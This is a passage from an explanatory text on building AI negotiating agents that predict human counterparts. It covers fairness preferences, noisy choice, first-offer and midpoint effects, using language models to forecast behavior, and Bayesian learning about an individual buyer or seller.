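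An acceptance curve combines the responses of people with different values of α. To fit the ultimatum data roughly, Fehr and Schmidt suggested that α is 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for another 30%, 1 for another 30%, and 4 for the remaining 10%. The first group accepts any positive share, while the others accept only shares of at least 25%, 33% and 44%, respectively. If nobody makes errors, the curve rises in steps at those four points, and adding the logit rule smooths the steps. The table shows both versions for a total of 100 points, with an illustrative λ of 0.1 per point.

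| Offer | Accept, without noise | Accept, with noise | Agent's average points, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 23% | 21 |
| 20 | 30% | 35% | 28 |
| 30 | 60% | 59% | 41 |
| 40 | 90% | 85% | 51 |
| 50 | 100% | 99% | 50 |

Without noise, the agent's best offer is 34 points, which nine in ten people accept, earning the agent 59 on average. With noise, the same offer earns only 47, because people with α = 1 barely prefer accepting it to refusing and refuse it 45% of the time. The best offer is then 46 points, which earns 52. An offer of 46 is much closer to the 40% or 50% that earns the most in real experiments, so an agent whose model includes fairness but not noise will offer too little.

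The curve still seems to overestimate how many people accept very low offers. It predicts that almost a quarter of people accept 10 points, while Güth and Kocher put acceptance near zero once offers fall a little below 20%. The assumed 30% share of people with no concern for fairness is probably too high.

### What the proposer could have offered

Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on the final amounts. Matthew Rabin had instead proposed in 1993 that people respond to intentions, returning kindness and punishing those who try to take advantage of them.

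Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested the two accounts in 2003 with a small version of the ultimatum game. The proposer could keep 8 points and offer 2, or choose one alternative, which varied. When the alternative was an equal split, 44% of responders refused the offer of 2. When it was keeping 2 and offering 8, 27% refused. When the proposer had no real choice, 18% refused, and when the only alternative was to offer nothing, 9% did. Inequity aversion predicts the same refusal rate in all four cases, since accepting 2 leads to the same outcome in each. The differences show that intentions matter, but 18% refused even when the proposer had no choice, which suggests that unequal outcomes bother some people whatever the intention.

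An agent can handle this by letting α depend on the reasons the counterpart can see. A seller will probably mind an offer of $150 less if the agent truthfully explains that the chain needs replacing. Intentions may also be one reason people treat fairness differently when one side is a machine. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people offered less to an AI than to another person.

### First offers

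Common advice to negotiators is to make the first offer and make it ambitious. The best-known evidence for this is *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001). In all three of its experiments, the buyer or seller who made the first offer got the better price. Galinsky and Mussweiler explained this by *anchoring*, in which people judge an uncertain amount by starting from a number they have just heard and adjusting too little. The advantage disappeared when the side receiving the offer thought about its own target, or about the other side's alternatives or limit.

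Later research supports making an ambitious offer more than it supports going first. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 90 studies covering 16,334 people. The average advantage of going first was 0.42 standard deviations, but corrections for publication bias reduced it to between −0.13 and 0.32, and most of the corrected estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between the size of the first offer and the final price was 0.62, and at least 0.37 after correction.

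A correlation like this could arise because ambitious people both open high and concede little. Petrowsky and colleagues therefore ran an experiment using Galinsky and Mussweiler's scenario, the sale of a pharmaceutical plant. They told 1,052 people acting as buyers that they could pay at most $25 million, and randomly gave them a first offer from the seller of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher first offers led to higher counteroffers and made buyers angrier and more pessimistic about reaching a deal. The buyers' later counteroffers are harder to interpret because the scripted seller refused anything below its first offer, so they may reflect that refusal as well as the size of the first offer.

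Anger matters because a better price is worth nothing without a deal. *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2023) studied this tradeoff in 26 million eBay negotiations, where a low first offer can lower the price but can also end the talks. In *Winning a battle but losing the war* (Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach), people in a laboratory market who made ambitious first offers earned less total profit because their negotiations took longer and failed more often.

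Some apparent anchoring may be reasonable inference. A first offer of $190 suggests that the seller has a high minimum, and a buyer who knows little about bicycles should take that into account. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of anchoring research, found weak or no effects from random numbers, which carry no such information. A first offer can also reveal that the person making it knows little. *When your anchor sinks your boat* links this difference in knowledge to a disadvantage in going first. For example, an agent buying a bicycle might offer $170 when the seller was about to ask for $160.

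The agent should predict that a more ambitious offer will shift the seller's counteroffer in the agent's favor but also make the seller more likely to leave. It should expect a smaller shift from a seller who has looked up recent prices.

### Meeting in the middle

Once both sides have named a price, people tend to favor offers halfway between the two. In the eBay data of Backus and colleagues, about 7% of offers fell exactly halfway between the two previous positions, counting a buyer's starting position as zero. People were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to accept these offers than the general trend would predict. They were also more likely to accept a halfway offer than one that was slightly better for them. If the seller has asked for $190 and the agent has offered $150, the seller may be more likely to accept $170 than $172.

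*Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found the same clustering at the midpoint in seven settings, including used-car sales between businesses, injury claims, rickshaw rides in India, and tariff negotiations between countries. This is strong evidence that the habit is widespread, but only a minority of offers follow it. In most of the settings, the average counteroffer moved less than halfway toward the other side.

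Splitting the difference between two offers does not usually split the surplus equally. Offers of $190 and $150 have a midpoint of $170, which gives the bicycle buyer and seller $30 each. If the buyer's agent had opened at $130, the midpoint would be $160 and the seller would get $20. A lower opening therefore helps the buyer if the seller still proposes the midpoint, but Keniston and colleagues found that sellers were less likely to do so after an extremely low bid.

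A language model may not share this human habit. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people and four small OpenAI models on the sale of a house. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. The median price between people was $230,000, the midpoint. When the models bargained against copies of themselves, three of the four had medians at or near $225,000. Stronger models may behave differently, but an agent should not assume that people will bargain as it would.

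### Waiting for the deadline

In 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found that a large share of agreements came in the final seconds before a deadline. Their participants bargained by computer for a fixed number of minutes and lost what they were bargaining over if they did not agree in time. Changing the details of the experiment affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

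Shortening the deadline does not seem to help either side get a better price. When Emin Karagözoğlu and Martin Kocher varied the time limit in a later experiment, opening offers, concessions and final shares stayed about the same, but tighter deadlines led to more failed negotiations.

The agent should expect the offers a person will accept to depend on how much time is left. If a seller has to clear out his garage by Sunday evening, his refusal on Friday is weak evidence about what he will accept on Sunday. He also loses little by waiting, so the delay may not be a mistake. The agent still should not wait until the last minute to make its best offer, since the seller might be away from his phone.

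### Each side's own idea of fair

Two people can both want a fair deal but disagree about what is fair, each usually favoring their own side. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, pairs of participants read about a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was demanding $100,000 from a driver, and then tried to settle it. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterward. Both groups read the same evidence, so knowing their role while reading apparently led people to interpret it in their own favor.

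*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, with largely similar results. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) also found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome in a simulated labor dispute favored their own side, and that more biased pairs had longer strikes.

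Listing the weaknesses of one's own case before bargaining can reduce the bias. When Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had people do this in *Creating Convergence*, failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

The bicycle seller's estimate of the surplus is therefore probably biased in his favor. If he believes the buyer would pay $220, he sees a surplus of $80, and with α = 0.5 his lowest acceptable price rises from $155 to $160. The agent might lower it again by showing him what similar bicycles have sold for. The agent's user may have the same bias, so the agent should also check her idea of a fair price against actual sales.

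### Conflicts that do not exist

Negotiators often assume that whatever the other side wants is bad for them. In 1996, Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec reviewed 32 experiments that included issues on which both sides wanted the same thing. Negotiators failed to realize this about half the time, and about a fifth of the time they agreed to something neither side wanted.

Suppose the buyer wants to collect the bicycle on Saturday, and the seller would like it gone by then. If the agent asks for Saturday, the seller may assume this is a favor and want an extra $5 for it. Or he may realize Saturday suits them both but pretend otherwise so he can still charge for it.

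David Loschelder and colleagues had business students negotiate the price and transfer date in the sale of a pharmaceutical plant. The Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move* reports that some pairs had opposing interests about the date. Loschelder's group found that a first offer could backfire when it revealed interests that the two sides shared. However, a later review by Petrowsky and colleagues found that going first was not a disadvantage on average in negotiations with several issues. The agent can avoid much of the risk by asking which days suit the seller before naming one.

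### Preferences and biases

A concern for fairness is a *preference*. A responder with α = 1 who refuses 20 points out of 100 gives up money but gets the outcome she likes better. The agent should treat fairness as one of her goals, just like money.

A *bias* works against the person's own goals. The litigants who read the evidence in their own favor wanted to settle on good terms, and the bias made that less likely. One test for a bias is whether people would stand by their choice if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Self-serving judgments of fairness fail this test, because considering the weaknesses of their own case made people settle far more often. The seller's assumption of a conflict over the collection date also fails, since he would change his mind on learning that Saturday suits them both.

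Splitting the difference is more ambiguous. Someone who accepts $170 but would have refused $172 has given up $2. This may be a mistake, or he may be willing to give up $2 to follow a rule that both sides consider fair.

Refusals made in anger are especially hard to classify. Wikipedia's *Ultimatum game* cites several experiments in which people accepted unfair offers more often when they had to wait before answering. In one, Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found that fewer than 20% of people accepted low offers when they answered immediately, while 60% to 80% accepted after waiting about ten minutes. An earlier experiment by Ronald Bosman and colleagues found no such change after an hour's wait.

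Suppose the bicycle seller angrily refuses $150 in the evening but would accept it the next morning. Anger may have made him forget that he needs the money, which would make the refusal a bias. Or he may have really cared about being treated fairly and been too tired by morning to insist on it. His behavior is the same in both cases, so the agent can forecast it without knowing which is true. But the agent does need to know which is true to judge whether it is acceptable to take advantage of his mood, and it can't learn that from price data alone.

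## Learning the model from data and from language models

The models described so far are formulas with a few parameters, such as λ for noise and α for how much someone minds having less. A designer can also train a neural network on thousands of human decisions, or ask an LLM what the seller will do. A trained network predicts best when it has plenty of data and the new situation resembles those in its training data. An LLM can make a forecast about almost any situation, but LLM forecasts understate how much people differ, and those from older LLMs also overstated how rational people are. Both methods work better when combined with a behavioral theory and some data on real people.

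### A formula against a neural network

Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 2,416 simple games. Each of the 4,673 participants played 20 of these, with a new opponent every time and no feedback between games. Eight payoffs described each game completely.

Their neural network took these eight numbers and predicted the share of people who would choose the first option. It contained no assumptions about levels, beliefs or noise. With three layers of 300 units, it had more than 180,000 adjustable parameters, while the formulas had two or three.

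In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points. The score runs from 0% for random guessing to 100% for the network.

| Model | Typical error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting 50% in every game | 29.6 | 0% |
| Equilibrium | 40.3 | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, noise, risk aversion | 14.8 | 82% |
| Two steps, noise, beliefs about others' noise, risk aversion | 13.5 | 86% |
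| The same two-step model, with noise that varies by game | 10.4 | 96% |
| Neural network | 8.5 | 100% |

Equilibrium's predictions have larger errors than always guessing 50%, because it usually predicts that everybody will do the same thing. It still scores 22% (24% in the preprint) because the score measures only how well predictions track differences between games. A quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion and separate beliefs about other people's noise did as well as the two-step formula, at 86%.

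The network is probably close to the best possible result, because only about 39 people made each decision and chance alone could move the observed share by up to 8 points. But the formulas' remaining errors show that the formulas miss regular patterns in how people behave.

### Turning the network back into a model

A network's forecast comes without a reason. If it gives an offer of $150 a 40% chance, the designer cannot tell whether that figure reflects the seller's likely confusion or offense. Zhu and colleagues therefore went back to the formula and used networks only to set its parameters separately for each game: the precision of people's own choices, the precision people expected of their opponents, and the mix of reasoning levels.

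Letting the number of steps and both kinds of precision vary brought the score to 97%, only one point more than fixing everyone at two steps and varying just the two kinds of precision. People's own precision averaged 9.3, but the precision they expected of others averaged 1.1, so they behaved as if their opponents chose almost at random.

Zhu and colleagues then tested which games made people's choices noisier by regressing the estimated noise on features calculated from the payoffs. People chose more precisely when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff. They chose less precisely when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when their own payoffs varied more, and when the options were hard to compare. In one game, the first option paid 17 or 30 points, depending on the opponent's choice, and the second paid 34 or 15. The averages are almost equal, but the options'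 payoffs differ a lot in each case. The comparison would have been easy if the second option had paid one point more than the first in both cases.

These features form an index of complexity. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 people, players took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on the index. The index is only a rough guide, because the correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24) and the features explained a third of the variation in the network's estimates of noise.

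An agent can still use the main idea by letting λ fall as an offer gets more complicated. Suppose λ is 0.1 per dollar when the agent offers the bicycle seller cash on collection, and he accepts $160 with probability 88%. If the agent instead offers a package that is also worth $160 to him, but includes a used helmet and pays part of the money next month, λ might be 0.05, and the probability drops to 73%. These values are illustrative, and the designer would estimate λ separately for simple and complicated offers.

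### How much data, and how far it carries

Collecting the data for this network cost less than $10,000 in base payments, because each person made 20 decisions in ten minutes for $2. A real negotiation takes days and yields one or two decisions. A marketplace like eBay or Xianyu has enough records to train a network, but a small developer with 300 past deals should fit a formula with two or three parameters.

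The network also works only with the game format it was trained on, so it cannot make predictions for a game with a third option, let alone a chat about a bicycle. A formula can handle a third option without retraining, although its parameters may be wrong for such games. The network's errors were no larger on the 500 new games, but the same procedure had generated those games, so the result does not show how well the network would predict choices in a different kind of game. Zhu and colleagues warn that outcomes, intentions and strategies can all be ambiguous in real life.

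Designers can also combine behavioral theory with machine learning. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) did this with a theory called BEAST. The combined model predicted decisions in unseen experimental contexts better than direct generalization from the data did. Including the theory helped even where data were plentiful and where the theory alone predicted poorly. For the bicycle agent, this suggests giving the network the logit curve's prediction as an input and letting it learn the corrections.

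### Asking a language model what people will do

Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble has the higher *expected value*, $6, but many people would take the $5. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLMs account for this. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 to predict people's answers to 9,831 choices between gambles, taken from an existing dataset in which at least 15 people had answered each problem.

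When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would nearly always choose the option with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a 0.94 correlation with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Larger models generally overestimated people's adherence to the rule more, and the smallest Llama's predictions had a correlation of 0.57. GPT-4o's predictions for monkeys were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for humans were.

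Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were erratic. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes ignored the probabilities, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with expected value. Reasoning slightly improved the correlation between GPT-4-Turbo's predictions and people's choices, from 0.60 to 0.64. But it also made the models give the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that everyone will make the same choice. As a result, the larger Llama's typical error rose from 34 to 40 percentage points. Asking the models for the share of people who would choose each gamble produced similar results.

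Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, in which a model sees someone's choice and infers what that person wants. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. But people also assume that others choose rationally, so this agreement doesn't show that the inferences are accurate. If a seller refuses $150 only because they are annoyed, an agent might infer that their minimum price is high, and most people would find that inference convincing.

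### Overestimating opponents

The guessing game, where the target is two thirds of the average guess, gives more direct evidence of how LLMs see their opponents. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 play 16 versions of the game, 50 times each, against groups of people described in the prompt. All the models except a small Llama guessed lower than people had. Alekseenko and colleagues concluded that LLMs think their opponents are more sophisticated than human players think theirs are.

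But someone who predicts the group correctly should guess well below its average. The fairer comparison is with the winning target:

| Opponents | Average human guess | Target | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Audiences at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

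All three models guessed too low against the undergraduates and the conference audiences, so they overestimated both groups. GPT-4o and Claude guessed too high against the first-year students, so they underestimated that group. In the first two rows, GPT-4o also came closer to the target than the average human did, and in the third it missed by about as much. For GPT-4o and Claude, the evidence that they overestimate human opponents is therefore weaker than their low guesses suggest. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills as its opponents, so some guesses may have imitated a typical player.

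LLMs do adjust to the opponent. Most of these models guessed higher against people with low scores on a reasoning test, and all five guessed higher against angry people. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used the same game and reached the conclusion in its title. An agent should therefore describe the counterpart to the LLM, although the LLM may still adjust too much or too little.

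### Newer models

The models in these experiments are old, and most have had several successors. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on predicting real people's choices in economic games and answers to personality surveys. It did not repeat the gambles from the earlier experiments.

Even the best language models made large errors. Given a person's earlier rounds in a game, models predicted that person's next choice on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average error of 17.7 points. GPT-4.1, from 2025, was off by 18.1, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol by 22.0. In guessing games against recorded human players, no model won more than 17% of its sessions. That may be better than chance, which would be 10% in a group of ten, but it is not impressive. These results show that greater general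 ability has not reliably made LLMs better at predicting people, though they do not show whether newer models' predictions still overestimate how rational people are.

Newer models also predict too little variation between people. The spread of Claude Opus 5's predictions was only 53% of the real spread, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 70%. Suppose sellers' minimum prices average $140, with a standard deviation of $15. An offer of $150 then satisfies 75% of them, but an LLM that has the correct average and only 53% of the spread would predict 90%. If a buyer would pay up to $200 and can make only one offer, her best price is $151 under the LLM's acceptance curve and $154 under the true one, which is a small difference. But at $151 she would expect an average gain of $45 when the true average is $38, so she might pass up another seller with whom she would gain more on average.

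Raising the *temperature*, the setting that makes an LLM's answers more random, does not solve this. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) varied the temperature and four other settings in Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Higher temperatures spread the guesses more widely around one level of reasoning, whereas people reason at different levels. The models also failed to learn during a game. Over ten rounds of a game in which players contribute to a common pot, people gradually gave less, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

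### Fitting a mixture of types

If a single prompt produces simulated people who are too similar, the designer can use several prompts. Manning and Horton did this with the 11–20 game, in which players get a bonus if they ask for exactly one shekel less than the other player. Without special instructions, GPT-4o's answer was 19 shekels 87% of the time, compared with 12% for human players.

Manning and Horton then wrote ten prompts describing different types of player, such as one who varies between one, two and three steps of reasoning. For each type θ, they recorded how often GPT-4o made each choice, which gives a distribution *P*_θ. They then looked for the weights *w*_θ that brought the mixture

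Σ *w*_θ *P*_θ

as close as possible to the choices of 108 real people, with no weight below zero and all weights adding up to 1. The type with one to three steps received 47% of the weight, and one that varied from zero to five steps received 34%. The mismatch with human choices, on a measure where 0 means identical distributions, fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

The same method works for the bicycle seller. Suppose that an LLM playing a seller in a hurry accepts $150 in 90% of runs, and one playing a seller who insists on an equal split accepts it in 30%. If 66% of real sellers accept, the mixture fits with a weight of 60% on the hurried seller and 40% on the other. With only two types and one price, some pair of weights will fit any acceptance rate between 30% and 90%, so a good fit here doesn't show that the mixture is right. The designer has to test it at other prices and with other goods.

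Manning and Horton deliberately demonstrated this danger with ten prompts, one for each number, of the form "You always pick 17". A mixture of these prompts matched the original data perfectly but failed on variants of the game, where people choose differently. Prompts naming historical figures did not fit even the original data, although the procedure gave Julius Caesar 89% of the weight. The mixture of reasoning types also worked on the variants, and in four new games it reduced the mismatch by at least 53% compared with GPT-4o alone.

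The results were weaker in the larger test, on 1,500 new games. The mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, but only 1.22 times as much as uniform guessing. Plain GPT-4o therefore did worse than uniform guessing, as did equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy with its standard τ of 1.5. All of these tests used GPT-4o, and a newer model might predict better on its own.

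### Training on human choices

*Fine-tuning* continues an LLM's training on new examples, which in this case are records of people's choices. The best-known result is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues made by fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did.

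Critics doubted that Centaur reasons as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task descriptions with an instruction to choose option A, and Centaur often still gave the answers that fit the original tasks. The second criticism is more serious for a negotiating agent, because a model that has learned the patterns in familiar experiments without using the instructions may also fail to account for what is different about a particular deal.

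Huang and colleagues found that Centaur ranked second of 20 models at predicting the distribution of a population's answers, but 18th at predicting individuals' answers. Its predicted answers had 93% of the spread of human answers. Centaur could therefore help a designer draw an acceptance curve for sellers in general, but it is a poor choice for predicting one seller's next move.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models on 649,394 examples from games, surveys and research papers. This improved predictions of distributions by 46% to 63% and predictions of individuals by 4% to 12%. The test questions were new but came from the same sources as the training data, so the gains on a different marketplace could be much smaller.

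### Correcting the forecast with a small sample

A designer who cannot retrain the LLM can measure its error and subtract it. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) recommend this for negotiation research but do not test it. Researchers would run large experiments between AI agents to estimate the likely results, and use smaller samples of people to find where those estimates are wrong.

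Suppose an LLM predicts that an offer 20% below the asking price would succeed in 90% of 10,000 bicycle listings. The designer picks 100 of these at random and finds out how the sellers really respond. The LLM predicted 88% acceptance for these 100, but only 74% of the sellers accept. The LLM overestimated acceptance in the sample by 14 points, so the designer lowers the estimate for all the listings from 90% to 76%.

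How much this saves depends on how well the LLM distinguishes one seller from another. If its predictions have a correlation of ρ with what individual sellers do, the best version of this correction makes *n* real answers as informative as

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

answers would be without the LLM. With ρ = 0.5, 100 real answers are worth 133. With ρ = 0.8, they would be worth 278, but LLMs' weak predictions of individuals make such a high correlation unlikely. The LLM reduces the need for human data somewhat and does not replace it. The 100 sellers also have to come from the population the agent will face, because a correction measured on bicycles may be wrong for cameras.

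For most developers, an LLM is probably more useful for extracting facts from the chat than for estimating probabilities. It can identify whether the seller has mentioned a deadline, another buyer or new tires. A logit model fitted to past deals can then use these facts to estimate the chance of acceptance, and the developer can see how much each fact contributed.

### Checking the predictions

The designer should hold out whole groups of data for testing, such as all of a seller's messages, all the data on one type of good, or a whole season. If a group is split between the training and test data, the model can score well by recognizing it. A stricter test is to fit the model on bicycles and furniture and try it on cameras, or to fit it on one marketplace and try it on another. The results of famous experiments are probably in an LLM's training data, so those experiments are poor tests of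 an LLM. Manning and Horton avoided this problem by inventing games and recording the predictions before any people played.

The second check is to compare the model with simple rules. The minimum baseline is uniform guessing, which beat plain GPT-4o. For haggling, a better baseline is the share of past offers that sellers accepted at the same percentage of the asking price. The agent should not use a complicated model that cannot beat this baseline on the held-out markets.

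The designer also has to check whether the stated probabilities are right. Among offers to which the model gives a 70% to 80% chance, about three quarters should succeed. With 100 such offers, anything from 66 to 84 acceptances is consistent with a true rate of 75%, so finding smaller errors takes more data. A common score for a single prediction is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. Lower scores are better. If 75% of sellers accept, a model that predicts 75% averages 0.19, and one that predicts 90% averages 0.21. Even this small gap corresponds to the $7 that the overconfident buyer expected and did not get.

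Past deals can only test the model at prices that somebody offered. If earlier buyers never offered less than 70% of the asking price, the records contain no information about how sellers respond to an offer of 50%, and a model that fits the records perfectly may still be badly wrong there. The designer should keep the agent within the tested range, or make a few lower offers that the user would honor and record what happens.

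## Learning about the individual during the talks

A model fitted to past deals describes buyers or sellers in general, but the agent has to bargain with one person. The agent can narrow its forecast during the talks because every offer, refusal and message is evidence about that person. How much it should learn from each one depends on how often people turn down deals that would benefit them, which the agent can rarely work out from a single conversation.

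### One refusal

Suppose an agent is selling a desk for its user, and the buyer's limit is either $80 or $100. These are the buyer's two possible *types*, and past sales suggest they are equally likely. The agent asks for $75, and the buyer refuses.

*Bayes' rule* turns the old probabilities into new ones. The agent multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would have done what the buyer did, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

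P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) / Σ P(action | *t*) × P(*t*)

where the sum runs over all types *t*. If everyone accepts any price below their limit, both types would have accepted $75. The refusal then has a probability of zero under either type, the formula divides zero by zero, and the agent can conclude nothing.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, built agents for a game in which three players trade colored chips that each values differently. When a player refuses a trade, the agents discard every possible valuation for that player that contradicts the refusal. They captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains, while people captured 59% in the version of medium difficulty. But the agents played only against each other. If a person refused a good trade by mistake, such an agent would permanently rule out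 that person's true valuation.

The logit rule allows for mistakes. Here it divides the buyer's gain (limit minus price) by *d*, which is 1/λ, so a larger *d* means noisier choices. The table shows what the refusal of $75 implies under three values of *d*.

| Divisor | Refuses $75 if limit is $80 | Refuses $75 if limit is $100 | Chance that the limit is $80, after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.0004% | over 99.9% |
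| 10 | 38% | 7.6% | 83% |
| 40 | 47% | 35% | 57% |

The buyer did the same thing in each row, so the agent's conclusions differ only because it assumed different amounts of noise. The top row is the most dangerous, because an agent that expects almost no mistakes treats one slip as proof. Allowing for a little random behavior largely prevents this. If the agent assumes a 5% chance that the buyer is choosing by coin flip, the figure in the top row falls to 80%.

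The agent can also learn about the noise together with the limit. If divisors of 10 and 40 start out equally likely, the refusal raises the chance of an $80 limit to 67%. It also raises the chance that the buyer is the noisier kind to 64%, since noisier buyers refuse good prices more often.

The agent can learn from counteroffers and messages in the same way. If buyers with the lower limit are twice as likely to answer with $60, that answer doubles the odds of the lower limit. With a divisor of 10, the chance of an $80 limit rises from 83% to 91%. But multiplying the odds for each action assumes that each is separate evidence. An annoyed buyer may both refuse and answer with a low number, and the agent would then count the same annoyance twice as evidence of a lower limit.

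The agent's conclusions also depend on which types are on its list. If the buyer refused the desk at $20, the logit rule with a divisor of 10 would put the chance of an $80 limit at 88%. He more likely no longer wants a desk, by a wide margin, but the agent can only conclude this if its list includes a buyer who has lost interest.

### What people want and how they err

Another buyer could pay $100 but considers anything above $80 a rip-off, and so behaves exactly like someone with a limit of $80. The agent can't tell the two apart from their refusals, however many it sees. Showing the buyer that similar desks sell for $95 might persuade someone who feels cheated, but not someone who has only $80.

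Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is much more general. They describe a person as a goal plus a *planner*, which turns the goal into actions and includes all of the person's biases. For any behavior and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behavior, so behavior alone cannot rule out any goal. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner produces the observed behavior whatever the goal is.

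The desk buyer's refusal fits at least four accounts:

- He wants to pay less than $75 and chose well.
- He would be glad to have the desk at $75 and made a mistake.
- He has no preferences and refuses out of habit.
- He wants to pay as much as possible and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve it.

Watching him for longer does not solve the problem, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual statistical remedy of preferring the simplest explanation also fails. Absurd accounts like the last two are among the simplest because they need no list of human biases, whereas a realistic account has to include details such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the goal and the planner of the realistic account also produces an account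 that is about as simple but has the opposite goal.

This part of the argument is weaker than the first because it depends on which programming languages count as reasonable for measuring simplicity, and because the claim that realistic accounts are complex is a conjecture with qualitative support. The theorem applies when the agent tries to infer what lies behind the buyer's behavior, for example to find a package he would like better or to judge whether he would regret a deal. It does not stop the agent from predicting the behavior itself.

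To learn that, the agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about what people probably want and what counts as a mistake. People must share many of these, since they often agree on who is being irrational. The logit rule assumes that buyers want to pay less and make costly mistakes less often than small ones. That is reasonable for most buyers, but it leads the agent to misread regular habits. For example, someone who turns down every first offer on principle will look like someone with a low limit.

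### Evidence that helps

The best evidence about noise comes from experiments in which researchers assign people their limits and pay them accordingly. Qian and colleagues did this with 216 people, paying them what they gained from trading. Because the researchers know each person's limit, they can rule out a secret limit when someone refuses a profitable offer, though the person may still have refused out of a sense of fairness. If about 8% of buyers with an assigned limit of $100 refuse a price of $75, a divisor near 10 is right for them. People may err differently when buying a desk they need.

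Direct questions help most when the counterpart has little reason to lie. The buyer may misstate his limit, but he will usually answer honestly when asked whether he can collect the desk himself. Offering some information first may also encourage him to answer. Kraus let both players truthfully reveal private information before bargaining in the resource-trading game where SIGAL, an agent with a learned model of human responses, outscored people. SIGAL revealed its information gradually. However, the bargaining affected scores more than the revelations did.

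Negotiating several issues at once helps the agent distinguish some explanations for a counterpart's behavior that it could not distinguish from price alone. Suppose the agent offers the desk for $75 with collection or $90 with delivery, and the buyer picks delivery. Delivery is then probably worth at least $15 to him. He may also resent the seller, but that should affect both packages about equally. The survey *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate with Humans?* by Lin and Kraus describes an agent by Catholijn Jonker and colleagues that estimated priorities in this way from the counterpart's past offers, assuming that each issue adds a fixed amount to the value of a deal. People who played the buyer against this agent did somewhat better than a copy of the agent did in that role, apparently because they forced it to concede more, so estimating a counterpart's priorities evidently does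 not protect an agent against a stubborn counterpart.

Past deals with the same person can reveal habits. If a furniture dealer has refused nine of the last ten first offers she received and then accepted nearly the same price, another refusal is weak evidence of her limit. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, since the agent has to assume that she didn't want to lose those deals. But that assumption is much easier to defend than a guess about a stranger.

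### Early agents that learned about people

The QOAgent showed early on that an agent with a model of imperfect counterparts can outdo human negotiators. Raz Lin, Kraus and colleagues presented it in *Negotiating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information* (2008) and tested it in two scenarios. In one, England and Zimbabwe negotiated over a tobacco treaty. In the other, a job candidate and an employer negotiated over five issues, including salary and working hours, with 1,296 possible agreements.

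The agent started with a short list of types the counterpart might be, each with its own values for every outcome, and gave them equal probabilities. After each offer, it updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule. To estimate how likely a type was to make an offer, it divided the offer's value to that type by the sum of that type's values for all possible offers. Bonardi's slides on the work, *Negociating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information*, give an example with two types. The offer has a likelihood of 0.21 under one type and 0.29 under the other, so the probabilities move from 50–50 to 42–58. After updating, the agent chose an offer that was good for itself and reasonable for the more likely type.

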